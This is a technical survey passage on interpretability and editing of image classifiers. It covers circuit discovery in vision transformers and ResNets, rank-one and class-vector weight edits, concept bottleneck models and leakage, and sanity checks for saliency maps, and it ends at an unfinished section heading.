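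However, different algorithms can produce the same responses. The artificial network shows that the proposed algorithm is enough to detect curves, but the evidence that InceptionV1 uses that algorithm comes from the patterns in its own weights. The comparison also covers only drawn curves. A separate question is how much of the classifier's accuracy the artificial units could restore if they replaced the natural ones. This is closer to Gao's proposal to run a model on activations calculated from the explanation.

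The rebuilt detectors were less robust than the natural ones to colour and texture. They captured the geometry of a curve but lacked some of what a unit needs to detect curves in photographs, where a change of colour or the edge of a patch of fur may form the curve.

The family of ten curve detectors was also incomplete. Using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), Gorton found more curve detectors, which fill gaps between the orientations of those ten. The new detectors are directions that don't line up with any single unit. This fits the claim that features are directions, but it means that even the best-studied circuit in the field had missing parts that an analysis of single units couldn't have found.

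### Searching for connections automatically

Studying ten curve detectors, about 0.1% of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons, took two long articles. Automatic methods search for circuits by removing as many parts of a network as possible without losing a chosen behaviour. The results are "circuits" in a weaker sense than in the curve detector research, because the search identifies parts that are enough for the behaviour but doesn't explain what each part computes.

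In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) search for connections between nodes in vision transformers. The nodes are MLPs and attention heads. Each attention head mixes information between patches using its own weights. Every node adds its output to the residual stream, so a later node's input is a sum of terms, one from each earlier node, and each term is an edge. Changing an edge alters what one node receives from another without affecting what the rest of the network receives. To keep the search manageable, the method treats all the heads in a layer as sharing one input. This gives about 2,000 possible edges in a ViT-B, which has 12 layers of 12 heads each.

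For each photograph $x$, the researchers need a corrupted version $\tilde x$ without the object. Software cuts out a zebra, for example, and an inpainting model fills the hole with plausible background. If $r_u(x)$ is the output of node $u$ for photograph $x$, the input to node $v$ becomes

$$\text{in}_v = \sum_u \big[\, i_{uv}\, r_u(x) + (1 - i_{uv})\, r_u(\tilde x) \,\big]$$

where $i_{uv}$ is 1 if the edge from $u$ to $v$ belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. Edges outside the circuit thus carry what they would have carried if the zebra had been absent. This is called activation patching.

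The search starts with all edges in the circuit and tests them one at a time. If replacing an edge changes the zebra score by less than a threshold, the edge stays replaced for the rest of the search. Żukowska and colleagues used 128 correctly classified photographs per class and set a threshold for each class so that the circuit would keep over 80% of the performance.

They then measured how often the circuit alone gave the right answer for photographs of its class. In a supervised ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges (fewer than about 200, by the count above) were almost perfect. The strongest rival method, which estimates each edge's importance from gradients instead of testing it, is faster but less exact, and it needed about ten times as many edges for similar accuracy. The main text refers to circuits for every ImageNet class, but the appendix lists thresholds for only 20.

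Circuits for similar classes also shared more edges. The circuits for two breeds of corgi overlapped much more with each other than with the circuit for revolvers, and the revolver circuit resembled those for rifles. The search used no information about which classes were related, so this is some evidence that the circuits reflect how the network is organised.

### Circuits made of features

An edge between two attention heads has no obvious meaning to a person. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) instead builds circuits from SAE features, which people can try to name. It averages each feature's activation over all patches and calculates the importance of a connection from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer as

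$$I(u \to d) = \frac{\partial m}{\partial d} \cdot \frac{\partial d}{\partial u} \cdot (u - u')$$

Here $m$ is the class score relative to the average score of all classes, and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$ across the dataset. If a "graffiti" feature is 3 above its median, each unit of its activation raises a "freight car" feature by 0.5, and each unit of the "freight car" feature raises the class score by 2, then the connection between the two features has an importance of 3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3. The procedure selects the most important features in the last layer, then the features in the layer before that contribute most to them, and so on back to the first layer.

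For a photograph of a Granny Smith apple, a circuit with three features per layer begins with green colour in layers 0 to 5. A round-shape feature appears in layer 6 and a round-fruit feature in layer 8. In layer 9, a feature active only for Granny Smiths combines colour and shape.

Replacing $m$ with the activation of a chosen feature lets us trace that feature instead of a class. The circuit for a feature that detects the upper half of a curve starts with colour-contrast detectors, which combine into a line detector. Line detectors combine into a simpler curve detector, and the line and curve detectors together produce the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order, although it has no attention steps. This similarity is better evidence for universality than a shared curve detector alone, but it comes from one circuit for one feature.

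To test the circuits, the researchers set every feature outside the circuit to its median. Faithfulness is then the share of the class score that survives:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

These are the percentages for 1,500 ImageNet photographs, averaged over circuits of different sizes:

| Circuit made of | ViT | DINOv2 | CLIP |
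|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 30.2 | 27.5 | 27.0 |
| Selected neurons | 61.4 | 42.8 | 32.4 |
| Selected SAE features | 94.1 | 85.1 | 82.3 |

The advantage over neurons is large in all three models. Two other tests separated good circuits from random ones less clearly. Removing the selected features eliminated 99.6% of the supervised ViT's performance by this measure, but removing random features still eliminated 78.1%. When the researchers ablated a circuit's features in one layer, the activations of its features in later layers fell by 54.5% on average, compared with 35.6% for random circuits.

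The readable example circuits are also much smaller than those elsewhere in the analysis, one of which uses 100 features per layer. The faithfulness scores are averages over circuit sizes, so they don't show how much of the Granny Smith score a circuit with three features per layer can account for.

SAE features describe the state of the residual stream between layers, so they capture what attention and MLPs do only indirectly. In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue that the connections between SAE features usually hold only for the inputs used to calculate them. They instead use transcoders, which learn to reproduce an MLP's output from its input using a sparse set of features. In circuits for icons of abstract concepts, they found that concrete features came before abstract ones, such as fire before "angry", while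 icons with written words used a different route. But they too reconstruct a separate circuit for each image. They also label features using only concepts that a language model marked as present in that image, which can make a polysemantic feature look as if it had one meaning.

### Circuits that survive changes to the dataset

The circuit a search finds can depend heavily on which photographs the search uses. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) tried to prevent this by keeping only the parts of a circuit that the search selects consistently.

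The main vision experiments look for circuits among 3,840 channels of ResNet-101. An ordinary search scores each channel on 50 photographs of a class, keeps the highest-scoring channels in each layer and sets the others to zero. The certified version repeats this search 1,000 times. In each run, each photograph has a 60% chance of being deleted, so about 20 remain. The certified version keeps a channel only if there is strong statistical evidence that the search would select it more than 95% of the time.

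Random deletion leads to a mathematical guarantee. Suppose someone swaps one of the 50 photographs for another. In 60% of the runs, the deletion would remove that photograph anyway, so the swap makes no difference. The probability of selecting a channel can therefore change by at most 0.4, and a channel above 0.95 stays above 0.55. With deletion probability $p$ and threshold $\tau$, the same reasoning covers $r$ changes as long as $\tau - (1 - p^r) \geq 0.5$, so the largest number of changes is

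$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For $p = 0.6$ and $\tau = 0.95$, this gives $r = 1$. A guarantee against one change in 50 is modest, but larger datasets allow more deletion. With 1,000 photographs per class, certified circuits still outperformed ordinary ones when the guarantee covered 59 changes.

Anani and colleagues prove something weaker than their claim that the certified circuit stays the same. A channel whose probability fell from 0.96 to 0.56 would still win a majority vote, but it would no longer pass the 95% threshold, so a new run could leave it out.

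The certified circuits were smaller and scored higher. These are the percentages of photographs for which the network gave the answer that counted as correct, at each circuit's best size:

| Test images | Full ResNet-101 | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV (unusual settings and poses) | 20 | 73 | 93 |
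| ImageNet-O (objects outside ImageNet's classes) | 81 | 93 | 98 |

On ImageNet, the certified circuit used 34% of the channels and the ordinary one 70%. The ImageNet result comes from the photographs used in the search, but the other three datasets were new. The improvement also depended on how the search scored channels. With two other scoring rules, ImageNet accuracy rose by only one or two percentage points. In a ViT-B, the best certified and ordinary circuits differed by at most about two points on any dataset.

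The network gets 93% of the ImageNet-A photographs wrong, so a circuit that is far more accurate can't be a faithful account of it. The circuits probably score so high because each is tested only on images with its own class label. A crocodile circuit that labeled every picture "crocodile" would score 100%, and setting other channels to zero removes much of the evidence for competing answers. The ImageNet-O result supports this explanation. None of the pictures in that dataset shows an object from ImageNet's classes, so the labels are presumably the classes that networks mistakenly assign. If so, a circuit that scores 98% makes the mistake more reliably than the full network does. Testing each circuit on photographs of other classes would show whether this explanation is correct.

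Żukowska and colleagues also test circuits on one class at a time. They partly address this problem by combining the circuits for two classes, and they report that the combined circuit can distinguish between the classes without further training.

### Using a circuit to change behaviour

Anani and colleagues don't use their circuits to correct a model, but the other two methods have both been used for that by their developers.

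Żukowska and colleagues looked for the circuit behind typographic attacks on CLIP. They searched with pairs of pictures, one with a misleading word added and one without, and averaged the difference in each component's output to get a direction for the text. To defend the model, they subtracted this direction from the outputs of components in the circuit wherever it was present. The table gives averages over the attack words:

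| | Large text | Many small texts | Text around the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, before | 39.1% | 39.4% | 39.5% |
| Attack success, after | 2.8% | 1.6% | 3.1% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, before | 34.7% | 34.7% | 34.4% |
| Accuracy on attacked images, after | 50.0% | 49.1% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy on clean images, before | 57.0% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Accuracy on clean images, after | 55.8% | 55.7% | 49.9% |

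The researchers chose the steering strength that would reduce attack success by about 90%, so that reduction is less informative than the defence's effect on accuracy. For text on the image itself, the defence lowered accuracy on clean images by little more than one percentage point and recovered most of the accuracy lost to the attack. For text around the border, it lowered accuracy on clean images by seven points. The same steering on random edges reduced accuracy about as much but was worse at stopping attacks, so the choice of edges mattered.

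Random edges did better in another experiment, which tested whether CLIP would match harmless pictures to captions with a dangerous word inserted. Steering along circuits for three kinds of gun reduced these errors from 11.7% to between 4.9% and 5.7%, without a clear loss in ordinary matching. Steering along random edges reduced them to about 9%, roughly 40% of the improvement from the circuits.

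*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses circuits to find spurious correlations. ImageNet's photographs of freight cars often show graffiti, and in the circuit for one such photograph, a graffiti feature fed directly into the "freight car" feature. The researchers found similar features for seven classes and ablated one per class. They then measured how well the class score separated photographs of the real object from photographs that contained only the misleading cue. The average rose from 0.854 to 0.904, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while overall accuracy fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. An existing method that analyses all the training images of a class reached 0.917. The circuit from a single photograph was therefore enough to find a feature that affected how the model scored other photographs, at least in classes already known to have spurious correlations.

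### Does a circuit describe the network?

Whether a part belongs to a circuit depends on what you replace its activation with when you test it. Suppose a unit has an activation of 5 for every image and adds 5 to the zebra score. Setting the activation to zero lowers the score, so the unit seems to belong to the zebra circuit. Replacing it with the median, or with its value for the same picture with the zebra removed, changes nothing, so the unit seems irrelevant. Both results are correct, because zeroing tests whether the score depends on the unit's output, while the other replacements test whether the unit carries information about this particular image.

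| Method | Parts | Replacement for removed parts |
|---|---|---|
| Żukowska and colleagues | Edges between heads and MLPs | Activations for the image without the object |
| Anani and colleagues | Channels | Zero |
| *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* | SAE features | Median activation |

The replacement also affects whether a circuit can reveal a spurious correlation. Inpainting keeps the background, so an edge that carries information only about savannah has almost the same value in both pictures. The search therefore drops that edge, even if the network relies on savannah to recognise zebras. Żukowska and colleagues see this as an advantage because it directs the search towards the object. Anani and colleagues also count it as a success that certification removed channels for hands and wrists from the circuit for digital watches. That is reasonable if the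 aim is a clean watch detector, but an accurate account of the network has to include wrists if the network uses them to recognise watches.

The circuit found also depends on the choice of photographs. Anani and colleagues summarise earlier studies which found that circuits in language models can change markedly when researchers paraphrase the prompts, and that explanations can seem faithful on the data used to find them but fail on other data. Żukowska and colleagues measured the effect in vision by searching for each class's circuit 20 times with different sets of 128 photographs. They compared circuits by dividing the number of shared edges by the number that appeared in either, and typically got values between 0.6 and 0.8. For example, two circuits of 200 edges each that share 150 would have a value of 0.6. Edges from attention heads were the least stable.

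They suggest that this variation reflects real redundancy, in which several overlapping circuits can do the same job, and that researchers should think of a distribution of circuits for each class. Redundancy would produce this pattern, because if either of two edges is enough, the search removes whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. But the overlap also grew steadily as they increased the number of photographs from 8 to 128, so part of the variation probably came from small samples.

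Anani and colleagues treat unstable parts as artefacts of the dataset and remove them. The two replies conflict when a network has backup components. If the search kept each of two interchangeable edges half the time, neither would reach the 95% threshold, and certification would discard both, along with the function they share. This did not visibly happen in their tests on GPT-2, a small language model, where certified circuits kept perfect accuracy on three familiar tasks with 38% to 75% fewer edges. Researchers could check for this problem in a vision transformer by removing the discarded edges together and testing whether the behaviour survives.

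## Changing weights and building in concept layers

Ablation and steering affect a network only while someone intervenes. For a lasting change, an engineer can edit the network's weights. Another option is to train a network with a layer of named concepts that people can correct. The two methods depend on a classifier's representations in different ways.

### Rewriting what a layer does with a concept

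*Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) adapted a method that David Bau and colleagues developed for image generators. The method treats a layer as a memory that links keys to values. A key $k$ is the activation vector that enters the layer at one position in the image, and its value $v$ is the vector that leaves the layer at that position. In a linear layer with weights $W$, $v = Wk$. To make the network treat one concept as another, researchers look for new weights $W'$ that turn the first concept's key into the second concept's value.

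Suppose a classifier fails on cars with wooden wheels. The editor takes a photograph of a car and makes a copy in which the wheels are wooden. The wooden wheels provide the keys $k^*$, and the ordinary wheels in the original provide the values $v^*$. The edit then solves

$$\min_{\Lambda} \sum_{(i,j)\in S} \big\| v^*_{ij} - f(k^*_{ij}; W') \big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^\top$$

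Here $S$ is the set of positions that show the wheels, $f$ is the layer's function, $d$ is the main direction among the keys, and $C$ records how strongly other keys use each direction. Only the vector $\Lambda$ can vary, so the change to the weights has rank one, meaning it responds to a single direction in the layer's input.

The factor $C^{-1}$ limits how much the edit affects other concepts. Suppose $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and other keys lie mostly along the first axis, so that $C$ is diagonal with entries 100 and 1. Then $C^{-1}d = (0.006, 0.8)$. In a linear layer, the edit changes the output for the wooden-wheel key $(0.6, 0.8)$ by about $0.64\Lambda$, but the output for an ordinary key such as $(10, 0)$ by only $0.06\Lambda$. Without $C^{-1}$, these changes would be $\Lambda$ and $6\Lambda$, so the edit would change the ordinary key's output more than the target's.

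The researchers tested the method on snow by editing VGG16, a convolutional ImageNet classifier, with a single picture of a police van in which they had replaced the road with snow. The edit mapped snowy road to road and lowered the error rate on real photographs of several other kinds of vehicle in snow. But on 246 ImageNet test images containing snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, or three fewer correct classifications.

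### Fine-tuning as the baseline

The usual alternative is fine-tuning, in which engineers train the network further on new labelled examples. Fine-tuning on the same police van did not help with vehicles in snow. Santurkar and colleagues also edited a CLIP model so that it treated the written word "iPod" as a blank area, which corrected every error in their typographic attack. Fine-tuning several layers corrected many of these errors, but only with certain settings. It also made the model worse in other ways, such as at recognising real iPods.

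For a larger test, the researchers used software to find concepts such as roads and wheels in existing datasets and repaint them in new styles. They took examples from one class, then tested the edited network on other classes and on styles that the examples didn't include. Their measure was the share of errors corrected,

$$\frac{N_{pre} - N_{post}}{N_{pre}}$$

where $N_{pre}$ and $N_{post}$ are the numbers of repainted images that the network got wrong before and after the edit. They counted only images that it had classified correctly before the repainting. With three examples, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Fine-tuning worked for the class in the examples but usually caused more errors than it fixed in other classes.

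A likely reason is that the two methods learn from different information. Fine-tuning on cars with wooden wheels only trains the network to answer "car", so it may learn that wooden wheels mean "car" and misclassify scooters that have them. The edit's target is the network's own response to ordinary wheels, which scooters also have. Ordinary training could use that target too, so the result doesn't show that rank-one changes are better than ordinary training. The edits also relied on more than the three examples, since the researchers chose the layer and other settings using validation images that included other classes.

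Weak implementations may also have made fine-tuning look worse than it is. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (2025) reports that once flaws in earlier implementations were corrected, fine-tuning a well-chosen part of the model outperformed specialised editing methods. The paper covers only language models.

### Newer edits and their side effects

*Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) judges an edit by whether it corrects the model's prediction on the given image (reliability) and on similar images (generalization) without changing its predictions on unrelated images (locality). Later studies don't always measure all three.

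Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, repeated the snow and typographic tests on CLIP vision transformers. Their class vector $\kappa_c$ is the average final representation of class $c$ after training minus its average before training. To remove the influence of snow, they calculate $\kappa_{snow+c} - \kappa_c$ and train part of the last layer to shift representations in the opposite direction. They compared this with training on class labels, and with a method that trains each altered image to match a clean representation. The table gives accuracy on the affected images, in percent:

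| | Snow, B/16 | Snow, B/32 | Snow, L/14 | Text, B/16 | Text, B/32 | Text, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Training on labels | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| Matching representations | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Class vector | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

On the two smaller models, matching representations clearly beat training on labels, which supports the idea that much of an edit's advantage comes from its target. On the largest model, however, training on labels did slightly better on snow and much better on text. The snow test had only seven classes of 20 images each, and the class-vector results had a standard deviation of 17 to 21 points across classes, so the small differences between the last two rows on snow mean little.

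Side effects varied between datasets. When Kim and Do edited the smallest-patch Base model to forget one class of handwritten digits, its accuracy fell from 99.9% to zero on that class and from 99.8% to 96.2% on the others. On photographs of textures, the edit reduced accuracy on the other classes from 82.3% to 72.9%, while temporary steering on images that resembled the target class reduced it only to 78.1%.

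A stricter way to limit side effects is to allow only changes that certain inputs can't detect. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *X-Edit*, use this to correct mistakes by medical vision transformers. They collect about 500 correctly classified "anchor" images and put their class-token inputs to a layer into a matrix $K_0$. They then calculate a projection $P$ for which $PK_0 = 0$ and restrict the edit to the form $\Delta W P$:

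$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer therefore gives the same output for the anchors' class tokens as before. The guarantee covers only these outputs, although Liu and colleagues describe it as ensuring that the edit won't disturb established representations. The same weights also process every image patch, and $K_0$ contains no patches. The layer's output for an anchor's patches can therefore change, and attention in later layers can carry that change to the anchor's class token. The guarantee also doesn't cover images outside the anchor set.

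On a liver-fibrosis task, the edit corrected all eight targeted mistakes and lowered accuracy by 4.25 percentage points, or about six of 141 test cases. Fine-tuning corrected the same eight mistakes but lowered accuracy by 56.74 points, or about 80 cases. The comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, which used only the mistakes and not the anchors. The success score is also calculated on the same images that the edit corrects, so it measures reliability but not whether the correction extends to similar patients.

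### Does an edit need an interpreted feature?

Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, used sparse autoencoder features to choose permanent changes to a classifier's last layer. To suppress a feature, the method changes the weight from unit $j$ to class $i$ to

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\, 1 - \alpha|c_j|)$$

where $c_j$ is the feature's contribution to unit $j$ and $\alpha$ sets the strength. In a ResNet-18 with ten classes, suppressing a "church" feature reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected the other classes. But an edit based on a single image did about as well without using the feature at all. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) reports that changing one well-chosen weight is enough to remove a class from a small network. Forgetting a class therefore seems too easy a task to show whether interpreted features improve editing.

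Churches and petrol pumps both activate a "tower" feature, but suppressing it lowered accuracy on petrol pumps and hardly affected churches. Flovik suggests that the classifier can also recognise churches by other features, such as stained glass. However, the formula ignores the sign of $c_j$, so two perpendicular features with contributions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ would produce the same edit. Even a successful edit may therefore affect more than the feature it targets.

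In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) instead let language models decide what to change. In one task, an agent had to move a bird species in Waterbirds from one class to the other. It never saw the images, but it could inspect activations and weights, make up to eight edits, and test them on a few labelled images. In a preliminary study, Claude Opus made over 90% of its changes to the classifier's last layer. It usually compared the average activations for the target images with those for other images, then changed the weights of the few units that differed most, a method that doesn't require knowing what any unit represents.

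The researchers also trained networks to be easier to edit. During training, they simulated edits of this kind and penalised the network if an edit failed on new images or changed other predictions. On one task with 30 classes, this raised the net score, which accounts for side effects, from 0.46 to 0.79 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and from 0.44 to 0.74 for Claude Opus 5.5. But in four of the nine combinations of dataset, task and network, standard networks were already easy to edit, and this training added little on average.

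| Method | What the editor needs | Test of generality | Test of side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Santurkar and colleagues | Pairs of pictures with and without the changed concept | Other classes and new styles | Overall test accuracy |
| Kim and Do | Images with and without the concept, and the model before and after training | New images of the edited classes | Accuracy on other classes after forgetting one |
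| Liu and colleagues | Labelled mistakes and anchor images | None in the main comparison | Overall test accuracy |
| Flovik | A sparse autoencoder feature | Test images of the class | Accuracy on each other class |
| Ropinski and Kranz | Five or eight labelled images and 64 that should keep their predictions | New images of the concept or error | New images outside the target that change or become wrong |

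Overall accuracy can hide damage to a rare class, so the last two side-effect tests are more informative. For models that answer questions about images, *ReasonEdit* (2026) tests generality with rephrased questions and newly generated, similar images. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that existing tests of locality for such models have serious gaps, and that these gaps are largely why practitioners often trust external memory or retrieval more than edited weights.

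### Networks that predict named concepts first

Concept bottleneck models avoid the search for a concept by assigning it a place in the network during training. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, give one layer exactly one neuron per concept and train each neuron to predict its concept from the image. The class prediction then depends only on these neurons:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = f(\hat c)$$

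For a photograph $x$ of a bird, $\hat c$ might contain predictions for "yellow wing" and "hooked bill", and $\hat y$ is the predicted species. If the model wrongly predicts a yellow wing, a person can change that value and run $f$ again.

The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, $f$ learns from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, it learns from the predictions of a finished $g$. In the joint version, both parts learn together by minimising the species error plus $\lambda$ times the concept error. These are the error rates on CUB with 112 bird attributes:

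| Model | Species error | Concept error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard network | 17.5% | 9.3%, using linear probes |

Koh and colleagues then simulated a person correcting the concepts. They corrected related attributes together, such as all the wing colours, and only when that part of the bird was visible. The independent and sequential models became substantially more accurate after several groups of corrections. The joint model, which was the most accurate bottleneck model without corrections, did not benefit. A variant that passed probabilities to $f$ instead of unbounded scores did benefit, but its species error before any correction was higher, at 22.4%.

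The researchers acknowledge that these results are optimistic. The simulated person never made a mistake, and every bird of a species had the same concept labels, set by majority vote. If most crows in the dataset had black wings, all crows counted as having them. A correction could therefore give the model information about the species that was not visible in the photograph.

### When a concept's name doesn't match its content

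The main objection to these models is that a concept neuron can carry information unrelated to its name. Suppose goldfinches and warblers both have yellow wings in a dataset. A model could give "yellow wing" a score of 0.9 for every goldfinch and 0.7 for every warbler. Both scores correctly count as "yes", so concept accuracy is perfect, but $f$ can use the difference to identify the species. If a person corrects both scores to 1, the model can no longer distinguish the two species.

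Researchers call this leakage. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage by comparing how much information the predicted concept $\hat C_i$ and the true concept $C_i$ carry about the class $Y$:

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y)$$

In the example, the true attribute gives no information about which of the two species is in the picture, but the predicted score is enough to identify it. A predicted concept can also contain extra information about other concepts.

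Koh and colleagues had already found a model whose neurons didn't work as their names suggested. They trained a joint model to grade knee X-rays with a very small $\lambda$, so that training prioritised the grade over the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives a later example, in which a model encoded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the name helped predict that the person was male.

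Concept embedding models give each concept a vector instead of one number. This can improve accuracy but leaves more room for leakage, as *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues. Measurements in *Measuring What Matters* (2026) fit this argument. The leakage score for extra information about the class was 0.052 for the original design and 0.098 for concept embeddings, though each figure comes from a single training run. A third design scored only 0.002 but predicts the class from the image instead of from the concepts, so a low leakage score doesn't prove that a model uses its concepts as intended.

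One fix is to round every concept to 0 or 1 before predicting the class. This removes the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage remains. The model can still encode a species by giving the wrong yes-or-no answer for certain birds. Training $f$ only on true labels, as in the independent version, keeps it from learning such a code but raises the species error on CUB.

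*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) adds a training penalty for information that the concepts don't need. On CUB, accuracy rose with each additional group of concepts corrected, which the paper presents as a sign of minimal leakage. The rise is useful evidence that people can correct the model, but weaker evidence about leakage, because a leaky model could show the same rise if the correct attributes supplied more information than the corrections removed.

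Leakage is hard to eliminate partly because the list of concepts is rarely complete. If two species differ only in a trait that isn't on the list, a model without leakage can't distinguish them. To capture such traits, some designs add a separate path from the image to the class. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* counts this path as another route for leakage and notes that removing it can substantially reduce accuracy. The path also weakens corrections, because the model may still detect the yellow wing through it after someone changes the concept to "no".

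### Editing or a bottleneck?

Editing an existing classifier takes much less work than building a bottleneck, which requires a new training run and concept labels for the training images. Liu and colleagues needed 0.2 to 1.3 seconds per correction, and the language-model agents typically took about three minutes per request. *Semi-supervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) reduces the labelling, but its model was less accurate than the fully supervised one until people corrected the concepts. Concept labels can sometimes reduce the number of training images needed, though. On the knee X-rays, a sequential bottleneck trained on about a quarter of the dataset performed as well as a standard model trained on all of it.

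The two methods also suit different errors. Someone has to identify a recurring mistake before making an edit, but the edit then works without supervision. A bottleneck lets a person correct a mistake nobody anticipated if it involves a concept on the list, but each correction applies to only one image.

Bottleneck models are somewhat less accurate than standard models on ordinary bird photographs, but they can be more accurate when a spurious correlation in the training data no longer holds in testing. Koh and colleagues gave each bird species its own type of background during training and shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard model's error was 62.7%, against 48.2% for the joint bottleneck. The researchers warn that this advantage depends on the choice of concepts and on what changes between training and testing.

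A successful bottleneck shows little about how a standard network represents birds, because it was trained to have concept neurons. The probes on the standard network are more relevant to that question. Their higher error suggests that the attributes are harder to read from its activations, but the network may still represent and use them.

Weight edits test an ordinary network. If an edit made using an image of a police van in snow also helps the network recognize other vehicles in snow, the layer probably handles snow in a similar way across those classes. Kim and Do's control adds some support, since random vectors of the same size lowered accuracy on snowy images instead of raising it. But this doesn't establish that the edit isolated snow. Santurkar and colleagues got better results when they matched the layer's response over the whole image instead of only the region with the altered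 concept, so the more effective edit was the one less closely tied to that concept.

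## Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how a classifier represents snow, so researchers can't check directly whether an edit or explanation targets the right representation. But they can train a network to answer "bullfrog" whenever a picture contains a smiley face. They then know at least one reason for its "bullfrog" answers and can check explanations against it. They can also build pictures from parts they control, or destroy what a network has learned and check that its explanations change.

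### Scrambling the weights

A saliency map is a heat map that gives every pixel of an image a number for its relevance to one output of the network, usually a class score. The simplest kind is the gradient. If $S(x)$ is the class score for image $x$, the map is

$$E(x) = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

so a pixel gets a large value if a small change to it would change the score a lot. Many other methods are variations on this. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Integrated gradients first averages the gradient over a series of images that runs from a blank picture to the photograph. Guided backpropagation traces the score back through the network but drops negative values on the way. Grad-CAM uses the channels of the last convolutional layer, so its maps are coarser.

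These maps often look convincing because they outline the object in the photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether the outlines depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a successor to InceptionV1, with random numbers in 17 steps, from the output back to the first layer. They did the same with small networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. A scrambled network can't recognise anything, so its saliency maps should differ from those of the original. The researchers compared seven main methods using two measures of visual similarity and the rank correlation between pixel values. As a baseline they used an edge detector, which draws outlines without a network.

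The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed when the network's weights were randomized, as they should. The guided backpropagation map hardly changed, even when every weight was random, and neither did the map made by multiplying it by Grad-CAM's. With integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers had random weights.

Gradient × input can highlight the same shape even when a model's weights are random. Suppose three pixels have the values (0, 0.9, 0), like a white stroke on a black background, and the class score is a weighted sum with weights (2, 1, −3). Gradient × input gives (0, 0.9, 0). With random weights of (−1, −2, 4), it gives (0, −1.8, 0). The stroke's value has changed sign and doubled in size, but the stroke still stands out because black pixels get zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues found the same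 pattern in real networks. When they scrambled the layers starting from the top, the rank correlation with the original maps stayed high if they ignored signs, but fell to about zero almost immediately if they kept the signs.

Even a plain gradient can trace edges in an untrained network. The researchers considered a network that slides one 3×3 filter $w$ over the image, replaces negative outputs with zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel $(i,j)$ is

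$$\sum_{k,l} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

where $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's output is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an evenly coloured area, the filter is active either everywhere or nowhere, so every pixel has the same gradient. Differences appear near edges, whatever the filter's weights are.

In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they memorised over 95% of them. Such a network has learned nothing about what a zero looks like. Its gradient and Grad-CAM maps differed from those of a network trained on the true labels, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the digit.

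Later work only partly supports this result. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified are sensitive to scrambling, but the outcome depended on how the random weights were chosen. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the outcome also depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, any two networks may respond mainly to that object. The paper used pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. The maps highlighted whichever object the network had to name, and both guided backpropagation and the gradient passed the test.

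So failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless for every task. Passing it proves even less, because a program that drew random dots, using the network's weights as the seed for its random numbers, would pass perfectly. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the test to a redesigned vision transformer and finds that its maps change greatly after scrambling. It takes this to suggest that the highlighted regions are what the model sees, but the result only shows that the regions depend on the weights.

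### Removing the parts of a bird

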